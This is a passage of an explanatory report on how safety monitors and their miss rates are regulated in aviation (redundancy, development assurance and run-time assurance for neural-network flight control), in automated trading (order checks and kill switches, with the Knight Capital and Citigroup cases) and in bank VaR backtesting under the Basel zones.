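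EASA accepts a design in which two failures could cause a catastrophe only if the manufacturer proves that more redundancy would be impractical. The FAA wrote "fault tolerance" instead of "redundancy" so that manufacturers would not read the rule as an instruction to install duplicate equipment. It does not expect the differences between the two agencies' rules to change the level of safety.

### Less rigorous development for independent functions

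Failure rates describe parts that wear out or break, but not design errors, because a design error is present in every copy from the start. For example, a program might calculate the wrong speed in a rare combination of conditions. Engineers can't test every possible state of a complex system, so regulators require a more rigorous development process when an error could do more harm.

ARP4754B, a guideline from the engineering body SAE International, grades the rigor of development from A, the strictest, to E. A function whose failure alone would be catastrophic needs level A. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, such as a control system and its monitor, the guideline allows lower levels.

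| Worst outcome | One function alone | Two independent functions, first option | Two independent functions, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the other at C or higher | Both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the other at D or higher | Both at C |

Each function must also have the assurance level that its worst failure requires. Level B may be enough for a monitor to detect a fault and shut down an engine, but the monitor needs level A if a false alarm could shut down every engine at once.

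These levels determine what requirements, reviews and tests the developers have to document. Nobody has established how many errors remain in a level B program, or that two level B programs together are as reliable as one at level A. The credit for using two programs is based on the judgment that independent teams are unlikely to make errors that have the same effect at the same moment. This credit does not relax the probability limits for hardware failures.

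Manufacturers therefore have to support the claim that the two functions are independent. Under ARP4754B, the functions should have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement does not affect both, and they should use different software and hardware. If they share software, an error can disable both, so the software needs the development assurance level required for a function that stands alone.

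The FAA's guidance describes three studies that look for common causes:

- A zonal safety analysis examines the equipment installed in each part of the airplane. Engineers check, for example, whether a leak from one unit could damage the wiring of the unit that monitors it.
- A particular risk analysis takes one outside event at a time, such as a bird strike, a burst tire or lightning, and traces everything it could disable.
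- A common mode analysis looks for shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacturing, installation or maintenance. If the same mechanic sets two sensors with the same faulty tool, both may be wrong by the same amount.

Some shared causes of failure are hard to find. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the signal that a monitor checks, which can prevent the monitor from detecting the fault. Engineers may overlook it if they list only the usual ways each part fails, so the FAA recommends that they also work backward from the catastrophe to the combinations that could cause it. These studies produce a reasoned judgment about independence, not a measured rate of joint failure.

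### Run-time assurance

A neural network that flies a drone may be unable to meet any of these levels, because nobody can write down and check what it should do in every situation. The standard ASTM F3269 instead allows an unproven "complex function" to control the aircraft if proven components keep its behavior within safe limits. This approach, called run-time assurance in the standard, is the design of monitor, switch and fallback that Hobbs and colleagues describe.

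*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft of the standard's second edition, which ASTM published in 2021 as F3269-21. One of them chaired the group that wrote the draft. Besides the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function, the draft includes an input manager, which checks data from unproven sources before the other proven components use them. Without this check, a faulty value from the complex function could corrupt the monitor meant to catch it.

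The standard requires two main kinds of evidence. The first is that the monitor, switch and recovery function were developed with the rigor that the complex function would have needed on its own. If the neural network's task calls for level A, the other components must also reach level A. The recovery function may perform worse than the network, for example by flying more slowly, as long as it is safe wherever the network operates.

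F3269 is more permissive than ARP4754B, which would not accept a second function below level C where a catastrophe is possible. Under F3269, the complex function may have no recognized level, so nearly all the confidence depends on the components around it.

The second kind of evidence concerns coverage. In every condition where the complex function will operate, the applicant must have a monitor that can detect its misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the applicant must develop it or rule out operation in that condition. Suppose a neural network can fly a drone at up to 60 knots. If the monitor's speed sensor is unreliable below 15 knots and the recovery function cannot turn the drone away from a boundary in time above 50 knots, the network may fly the drone only between 15 and 50 knots. A better sensor or recovery function would widen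 the permitted range.

F3269 requires a development level for the monitor instead of setting a maximum miss rate, and it treats the monitor as either covering an operating condition or not. This works well when the monitor checks a quantity the aircraft can measure reliably, such as altitude or distance from a boundary. It works less well when the monitor has to recognize an obstacle in a camera image, because even level A software may miss the obstacle. The applicant would need to test separately how often that happens.

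The draft also left the problem of failed monitors and fallbacks largely to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues write that a monitor should consider whether the recovery function is available before switching to it. The working group discussed this but left it out of the component requirements because it considered such guidance too design-specific. A recovery function that the aircraft needs once a year can be broken unnoticed for most of that year, so a designer still needs self-tests or inspections like those for airliners.

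### The F-16 system and its false alarms

An appendix to F3269 uses automatic ground collision avoidance as an example. The F-16 system that rescued the unconscious student over Arizona in 2016 continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the recovery. The pilot can override it.

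If the system triggered earlier, it would have more room for errors in the map, the measured position or the predicted path, so it would miss fewer collisions. In the 2016 dive, the jet lost more than 900 feet a second. If the system had triggered three seconds earlier, the recovery would have started at least 2,700 feet higher.

Fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground. At 480 knots, a jet covers about 2,400 feet in three seconds. If a collision-avoidance system intervened three seconds early, it would take control from a pilot who planned to pull up just before a ridge, perhaps during an attack. The designers therefore ranked their goals. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. It waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted.

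Giving collision avoidance the lowest priority can still save more lives, because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose a sensitive version misses 2 percent of impending collisions when it is on, but annoys pilots into switching it off for a tenth of their dangerous flying. It would then fail to act in 11.8 percent of impending collisions. A less sensitive version that pilots always leave on would do better even if it missed 5 percent.

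The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the system in 2014, and by the early 2020s it credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In several of these rescues, the pilot was unconscious or disoriented and could hardly have recovered alone. The rescues are good evidence that the system can save pilots, but weaker evidence of how often it fails to, because a list of rescues leaves out the misses. Even ten successes in a row would support only the claim that the system misses fewer than 26 percent of the emergencies in which it is needed. To estimate the miss rate, the Air Force would also have to count every collision with the ground by an equipped F-16, and establish in each case whether the system was on and whether a recovery was still possible.

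## Automated trading: order checks, kill switches and their tests

The designers of the F-16 system delayed its intervention as long as they could, because pilots switch off a system that interrupts them too often. Trading firms face a similar conflict, because a check that stops a mistaken order can also stop a genuine large one, and the price may move while someone finds out which it was. Regulators require these checks and penalize firms whose checks are inadequate, but they let each firm set its own limits on the size of an automated order and on how far its price may be from the market.

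### From the algorithm to the exchange

A large order rarely goes to the exchange whole. Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares at $50. An algorithm divides this "parent" order into "child" orders, perhaps 500 of them for 200 shares each, and a program called a router sends each one to an exchange. Along the way, the firm's computers typically apply four kinds of check:

1. A price check compares the order with the current market price. With a limit of 5 percent, it rejects an order to buy the $50 share at more than $52.50.
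2. A size check limits the number of shares, the value of the order, or its size relative to the stock's average daily trading volume.
3. A repetition check counts duplicate orders, or all messages sent within a short period.
4. A credit or capital check adds up existing positions and outstanding orders, and rejects an order that would take a customer or the whole firm over its limit.

Each check catches different errors. Suppose the router fails to track how many shares it has bought and keeps sending ten child orders a second. Each order is worth only $10,000 and has a normal price, so it passes the price and size checks, but the firm buys $6 million of shares every minute. Only a check that counts orders or adds up their value can detect this, and it must examine the orders after they leave the router.

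Once trading begins, people and programs monitor it in real time. If something goes wrong, they can use a kill switch, which cancels every order that the exchanges have not yet executed. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever the algorithm bought and may have to sell it at a loss.

### Blocks and warnings

A hard block is a check that stops an order and that nobody on the trading desk can override. A soft block only displays a warning, which the trader can dismiss. This makes the trader part of the safety monitor, so the miss rate has to include the correct warnings that traders dismiss. If a program flags 98 percent of mistaken orders and traders dismiss 30 percent of those warnings, the program and the traders together let through about 31 percent of mistaken orders.

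Stopping a legitimate order can be expensive, so firms don't make every limit a hard block. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a British bank regulator's decision against Citigroup's London trading firm, describes an example from May 2018. A client was moving 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. Both orders were rejected because each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase in time to resubmit 2 million shares of it, but found the rejected sale only after the close. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

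### What the American and European rules require

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those whose customers trade through that access. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't simply rely on a customer's assurance that its software is safe. For example, according to the National Law Review, SEC staff allow a broker to hand specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker, if the customer is better placed to run them and does not trade for its own account.

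The SEC's market access rule, explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires a broker to review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year and document the review. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 puts more emphasis on testing. The version that applies in Britain is in the FCA Handbook as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). A firm must have clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before using or substantially changing it. The firm must also check that the algorithm works correctly with the exchange's system and set limits in advance on, for example, the number of instruments it trades and the value of its orders.

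Each year, the firm assesses its own compliance. Its risk management function writes a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. The firm must correct any deficiencies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires the assessment to test whether the trading systems and their controls can withstand heavier order flow or market stress. During trading, the trader in charge and a separate risk function must both monitor the orders. The firm must also have a kill switch, which the Commission calls "kill functionality".

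| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Working controls on every order | Tests of the algorithm, then trading within preset limits |
| During trading | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Monitoring by the trader and a separate risk function |
| Every year | Documented review and chief executive's certificate | Self-assessment, validation report and stress test |
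| Who sets the order limits | The broker | The trading firm |
| Maximum miss rate | None | None |

Neither rule limits the share of dangerous orders that the checks may miss. Under the American rule, regulators judge whether the controls were reasonable, and the certificate makes a senior person answerable for them. The European regulation sets numerical requirements for capacity and speed. The stress test must use twice the highest volume of messages and of trades from the previous six months, and live alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. A system could meet both requirements and still let an enormous order through because someone set the limit too high.

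Firms also decide when to give an algorithm more freedom. A European firm must notify its regulator that it uses algorithmic trading, but it doesn't need approval for each new algorithm or each increase in an algorithm's limits.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

In the *Market Access Rule* section of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, describes recurring weaknesses in firms' controls. Some firms set limits that made no sense for their business, or could not show how they had chosen them. Others exempted certain types of order from price checks, or raised a customer's limit for the day without making sure it later returned to normal. Some relied on an exchange's or vendor's checks without understanding how they worked. Firms also failed to document their annual reviews, and some did not even list the controls they had reviewed.

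FINRA's examples of good practice include testing whether hard blocks trigger, and requiring staff to record why they released an order after a warning. A supervisor can then check those reasons. FINRA doesn't report how many test orders got past the blocks or how many releases turned out to be mistakes. A firm that recorded both numbers could calculate at least part of its miss rate.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, but large differences in testing. Some firms ran simulations frequently and added each new episode of market stress to their test data. Others used simple tests that covered few market conditions, or had no written test procedures. The FCA based the review on the firms' self-assessments and supporting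 documents, a data request, and meetings. The term "false negatives" appears only once in the review, where it refers to algorithm changes that firms should have classified as material but did not.

According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA gave each of the ten firms individual feedback and asked two of them for attestations, which are formal assurances that they will make the required improvements.

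The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, examined pre-trade controls with them in 2024, after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022 (Deloitte, *Mind the gaps*). Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reports that most firms had made these controls part of their trading and risk management. National regulators still differed in what they expected of the controls and their testing, so ESMA (2026) published a briefing to make regulators' practices more consistent. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why.

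### Knight Capital: no check after the router

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to Power Peg, a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its router's servers. In 2005, engineers moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that a customer's order was complete, without retesting the program.

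In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had once activated an old program called Power Peg. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, it started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer detected that the parent orders were complete.

The router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others that it had sold but didn't own.

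Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached the router. They correctly let through 212 ordinary orders, and the error arose afterward. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so even a size check after the router would probably have passed nearly all the router's orders. A price limit covered the router but exempted orders like these, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

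The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have stopped the trading after about one second.

In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff noticed the large position on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the account's limit, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from.

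Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight had also reviewed its controls and certified them. Its first review mostly listed the checks and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

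The chief executive's certificate, signed in March 2012, stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found it defective because it did not state that the controls themselves complied. The chief executive believed at the time that he was certifying the controls, and correct wording would not have stopped any orders. A measured miss rate for Knight's existing checks might also have looked excellent, because it would not have counted errors that arose after orders had passed those checks.

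Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, but kept its market access.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and a missing limit

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened to the basket.

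| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's systems therefore blocked $255 billion before trading began. The algorithm rejected the $7 billion of orders in the third row because data was missing or their markets were closed for a holiday, not because of a size check.

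The order-entry system showed the trader 711 warnings in one window, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the other 646 were soft warnings. The trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, without reading them, and did so. Hundreds of extra warnings added little protection because the trader made a single decision about the whole window. If each soft warning had had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting the trader, at least one would almost certainly have done so.

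Missing market data also weakened two other safeguards. The trader checked the basket's value in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Without a price, the system multiplied by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket triggered a warning, but it appeared at the bottom of the list and stated only that the value could not be found. A final confirmation window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

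In London, Citigroup had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had had one since May 2013. By the time of the accident, that limit was $4 billion and would have stopped the entire order. London had a $2 billion hard limit for each stock. The average stock order in the intended basket was worth about $166,000, so an order of that size could be made about 12,000 times too large and still pass. A hard limit based on daily trading volume would also have stopped the whole basket, but Citigroup applied that limit only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

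After trading began, four automatic checks suspended orders worth $163 billion. One suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the accident. At 15 percent, the check suspended only eight orders. According to the FCA, a 5 percent threshold would have stopped more orders and reduced the amount sold.

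Live monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader discovered the mistake alone after noticing an unexpected position, and cancelled the orders at 9:10 after several attempts. The second team sent an email about 20 minutes later, at 9:31, and followed up four hours after that when nobody answered.

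By then the algorithm had been selling for almost 14 minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and a European share index fell by just over 4 percent. The loss would probably have been much larger if the algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the whole day. It did this to follow normal trading volume, not as a safety measure.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million and set the price threshold back to 5 percent. These changes would stop the same order, but not every version of the mistake. If a trader wanted to sell $500,000 of shares and used the wrong field again at the same index price, the resulting $3.8 billion basket would pass the new basket limit. A new limit on daily volume might still catch some of its orders.

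The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024). The FCA based its fine on the seriousness of the failings and on the trading desks' revenue since May 2013, when New York got the basket limit that London lacked. The PRA had also ordered an outside review of the controls. Neither regulator withdrew Citigroup's permission to trade in its penalty notice.

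### Audit scores and a check that had stopped working

In 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors gave controls in the share-trading business an effectiveness score of 88 percent and those on the desk that later made the basket error 79 percent. In November 2020, the desk's score was 61 percent, meaning the auditors considered about 19 of the 31 controls they tested effective.

These percentages count controls, not dangerous orders, so they aren't detection rates. A minor manual check counts as much as the main limit on order size. A limit that the firm never installed lowers the score only if the auditors notice it is missing. The scores did show that the controls needed work. The auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks, almost two years before a trader dismissed 646 of them at once.

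An existing check can also fail unnoticed. In January 2021, Citigroup disabled some checks in its router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate child orders, along with checks on price and volume. In May, the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order. The firm's own monitoring detected nothing because it relied on notifications from the disabled check.

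The duplicate check had been off for about four months, a latent failure like those that aircraft manufacturers must limit. With only an annual test, it could have stayed off for longer. If Citigroup had sent a pair of identical test orders through a copy of the live system each morning, it could have found the fault within a day. The copy would need the same software and settings as the live router, and the test would have to cover the whole path of an order. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticized Citigroup for testing each system separately, because such tests can miss gaps between systems.

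### Whether regulators should set a maximum miss rate

Supporters of a numerical limit can argue that testing is unusually easy in trading. Engineers can send thousands of mistaken orders to a simulated exchange overnight without endangering anyone. The regulator could specify the errors to test, such as a misplaced decimal point, an outdated price, a missing data feed or a router that sends the same order repeatedly. Banks already have to count the misses of their trading-risk models, so the idea would be familiar to them. A numerical limit would also give firms a clearer target than "reasonably designed" and help regulators identify weak controls before an accident.

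Such a test would have exposed several of the failures described here. One test basket with the value in the wrong field would have revealed the missing limit in London, and one simulated router fault at Knight would have shown that no automatic check stopped the orders.

The main objection is that dangerous orders are too rare and varied to give a stable miss rate. Suppose a firm has 20 seriously mistaken orders a year and its checks miss one. The best estimate of the miss rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 25 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 mistaken orders without a miss, which would take about 150 years at 20 a year. The firm would replace its software and change its limits many times in that period.

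Artificial orders give testers enough cases to measure a miss rate, but the rate still depends on which errors the testers choose. A firm whose checks stop 990 of 1,000 typing errors has a miss rate of 1 percent in the test, even if it has no protection against a faulty router.

It is also unclear what counts as a miss. If the whole Citigroup basket counts as one demand, the hard blocks at order entry had a miss rate of 100 percent. If each of the 349 stock orders counts separately, the rate was 83 percent, and measured by value it was 44 percent. If only completed sales count as misses, about 0.3 percent of the basket's value got past all the safeguards, including the trader's own cancellation. All four figures are correct, so a firm could report whichever makes its controls look best.

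Some misses also cost far more than others. If a firm's checks stop 999 of 1,000 mistakes that would each have cost $10,000, they save about $10 million. A single miss on the scale of Knight's would cost 46 times that amount. Regulators would also have to limit false alarms, as they would with any miss rate.

These objections are strong against using a single miss rate counted in live trading, but much weaker against requiring firms to pass a test for each known type of error. They don't justify leaving those errors untested. The list of test errors can never be complete, but regulators could add to it after each accident.

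Regulators could also limit the damage that a firm's systems can do before they stop automatically. This would protect against errors that nobody has thought of, as long as the stop itself works. The largest unwanted position is roughly

position limit + rate of trading × time needed to stop.

Knight's position grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a $50 million limit that stopped trading after a ten-second delay would have kept the position to about $75 million instead of $6.65 billion. Such a limit causes few false alarms in an account that normally holds little, like the one where Knight's unexplained trades accumulated. It works less well where large positions are normal. Citigroup's trader expected a position of more than $1 billion that morning, so a limit low enough to catch the mistake early could also have stopped legitimate trading.

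## Trading-risk models: counted misses that change capital and permission

Banks must hold capital against trading losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much they need. Supervisors count how often these models underestimate losses. Since the late 1990s, a bank whose model does so too often has had to hold more capital, and it can lose permission to use the model. Trading firms have another safeguard, checks meant to catch mistaken orders, but no regulator limits the share of those orders that the checks may miss.

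### Value at risk and backtesting

The traditional estimate is value at risk, the daily loss that the bank should exceed on 1 percent of days if the model is right. One common method calculates what the bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days. If the fifth-largest loss is $10 million, value at risk is about $10 million, and the bank should lose more than that on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year.

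Backtesting checks whether it does. Each day, the bank compares its result with the model's estimate and counts a loss larger than value at risk as an exception. The test comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors whose standards have no legal force until countries adopt them.

The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, requires two counts of exceptions. The first uses the bank's actual results, which exclude fees and commissions but include trades made during the day, which the model isn't designed to predict. The second uses the results the bank would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The higher count applies. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by omitting data.

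An exception resembles a monitor's miss because the loss was larger than the model estimated. But the model does not stop any trades, and even a correct model produces about 2.5 exceptions a year. A bank that never has one is probably overestimating its risk. The exception rate is a share of all trading days, whereas a monitor's miss rate is a share of dangerous situations. Because the model covers all of the bank's trading, by people as well as algorithms, supervisors can't use the count to judge a particular algorithm.

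### Three zones and their multipliers

Supervisors sort banks into three zones by the number of exceptions in the past 250 trading days. A bank's capital requirement is its model's risk figure times the multiplier for its zone.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in the 1996 text | Multiplier in the current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now "amber") | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
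| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The multipliers in the current text are lower because they apply to a different risk figure, expected shortfall. This is the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, adjusted for how long the bank would need to sell its positions. The backtest still uses value at risk. In both versions, a bank in the red zone needs a third more capital than a bank in the green zone with the same risk figure.

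The multiplier therefore limits how much a bank can trade. A bank with $400 million of capital for trading can support a risk figure of $267 million in the green zone but only $200 million in the red zone. If it can't raise more capital, it has to cut its positions by a quarter.

The Committee chose the increases to offset the model's apparent error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true exception rate of 2 percent. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the model's loss estimate would have to be about 13 percent higher to bring that rate down to 1 percent. The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is also about 13 percent.

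Under the 1996 text, a bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase if it proves that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, and the supervisor may prohibit the model.

### How often the test is wrong

If a model's true exception rate is *p* and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

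where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, with *p* equal to 0.01, the probabilities of zero to four exceptions add up to 89 percent. The table follows from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
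| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 4% | 3% | 43% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

A model with a 2 percent exception rate, twice the permitted rate, has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. Starting the yellow zone at three exceptions would reduce that chance to 12 percent, but it would also move 46 percent of correct models out of the green zone. The Committee used three zones because it concluded that no single limit keeps both errors low, passing inaccurate models and penalizing correct ones.

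A yellow result is weak evidence against a model if most models are correct. Suppose 80 of 100 banks have correct models and the other 20 have models with a true miss rate of 2 percent. On average, about 9 of the correct models and 11 of the faulty ones will leave the green zone, so nearly half of the banks outside it will have correct models. A correct model also has about a two-thirds chance of leaving the green zone in at least one of ten separate years.

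A green result does not prove that a model is correct either. By the zero-miss calculation used for other monitors, even a year without exceptions shows only that the exception rate is below 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With four exceptions, the rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. Under the Basel test, a model counts as correct until the number of exceptions makes that implausible, whereas in a test-track trial the manufacturer must show that its monitor works.

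More data would help. Over 1,000 days, the Committee's method would start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions, and a model with a 2 percent exception rate would stay green only about 10 percent of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and the bank may change its model and positions in that time. A supervisor who wants to act within a year must accept a high rate of errors in classifying models, and a graduated penalty limits the harm from each one.

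### When a trading desk loses its model

The current standard also tests each trading desk, such as the group that trades government bonds. A desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1 percent level, or more than 30 against a second, lower estimate that its losses should exceed on 2.5 percent of days. If a desk fails, the bank must calculate capital for all the desk's positions with the standardized approach, a formula with risk weights that supervisors set in advance.

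A correct model would almost never fail this test by producing 13 exceptions, but very poor models can also pass. A desk with a true exception rate of 3 percent stays within the 12-exception limit 96 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 5 percent does so 52 percent of the time. The second limit adds little. If results are normally distributed, the desk with the 5 percent rate would exceed the lower estimate on about 21 days, well short of the 31 needed to fail.

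One argument for such a high limit is that a large bank has many desks. If a bank had 50 desks with correct models and a desk failed at five exceptions, about five would lose permission every year by chance. But under the high limit, a desk that underestimates its risk by nearly 30 percent still has about an even chance of passing.

A desk must also pass a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the risk model's daily results with those from the more detailed pricing models that traders use. The comparison can reveal that the risk model omits something important, even in a year without large losses. The test ranks each set of results from worst to best. The correlation between the two rankings must be at least 0.70, and the largest gap between the two distributions must be no more than 0.12.

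A desk that fails either test can use its model again only when its attribution results are in the green zone, which has stricter limits, and its exceptions over the past 12 months are within their limits. If desks that pass account for less than 10 percent of the bank's total capital requirement for trading, the whole bank loses the right to use its models.

### Exceptions that come together

The calculations above assume that each day's result is independent, but large losses tend to cluster because markets stay volatile for weeks. Suppose a model produces 25 exceptions in ten years, the expected number, but 20 of them fall in one year. The bank would probably stay in the green zone for nine years and then move to the red zone in the middle of a crisis, when capital is hardest to raise.

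A count also doesn't reflect the order of the exceptions. Four in one week leave a bank in the green zone, just like four spread over a year, although consecutive losses can exhaust its capital much faster. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) makes this criticism of the Basel test and notes that many tests for clustering have been developed since Christoffersen's work in 1998. The order can be very informative because, with a correct model and independent days, two exceptions in a row should occur in only about one year in 40.

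The Basel Committee anticipated part of this objection in 1996, when it acknowledged that a sudden change in markets could give an accurate model ten exceptions with the same cause. It said a supervisor might then simply require the bank to update its model quickly. During the pandemic, EU law allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model. This avoids punishing banks for an event that few models could have predicted, but it also weakens the penalty when losses are largest.

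Whether such leniency is justified depends on whether a better model could have adapted. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2014) compared large American banks' models with simpler statistical ones. The banks' estimates were very cautious before the crisis, but during it their exceptions were too frequent and came in clusters. A model that adjusted quickly to recent volatility had fewer exceptions and no clustering, so at least some of the banks' exceptions were avoidable.

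### Small and large exceptions

A bank with a value at risk of $10 million records one exception whether it loses $11 million or $500 million. Under the 1996 text, the supervisor may treat a loss far above the estimate as more serious. That judgment matters in the yellow zone, but four enormous losses in a year would still leave the bank in the green zone.

Using expected shortfall to set capital is a partial answer, because expected shortfall depends on the size of the worst losses, but it is harder to backtest. According to *On E-Backtesting* (2026), existing methods often require restrictive assumptions, work only for a sample size fixed in advance, or reach their stated error rate only in very large samples. The paper analyzes a newer method by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that avoids these problems.

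The idea resembles a series of bets against the model. A simplified version for value at risk starts with a score of 1. The supervisor multiplies the score by 1.99 after an exception and by 0.99 after any other day. If the model is correct, the score stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. Five exceptions in 25 trading days give a score of 25.5, enough to reject the model. Five exceptions in a full year give only 2.7. To test expected shortfall, the supervisor can increase the score more after larger losses.

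A supervisor can check such a score every day without giving the model extra chances to fail, unlike a test with a fixed sample size. The Basel standard allows banks to run additional statistical tests, but the zones still depend only on the number of misses.

### Banks that overestimate their risk

Banks can avoid exceptions by reporting a value at risk that is too high. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 daily results from the six largest Canadian commercial banks. A correct model would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19 to 79 percent.

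They attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to the way banks combined estimates from different businesses. If two unrelated desks have normally distributed results and values at risk of $6 million and $8 million, their combined value at risk is $10 million, because their worst days rarely coincide. A bank that adds the two figures reports $14 million, which is 40 percent too high.

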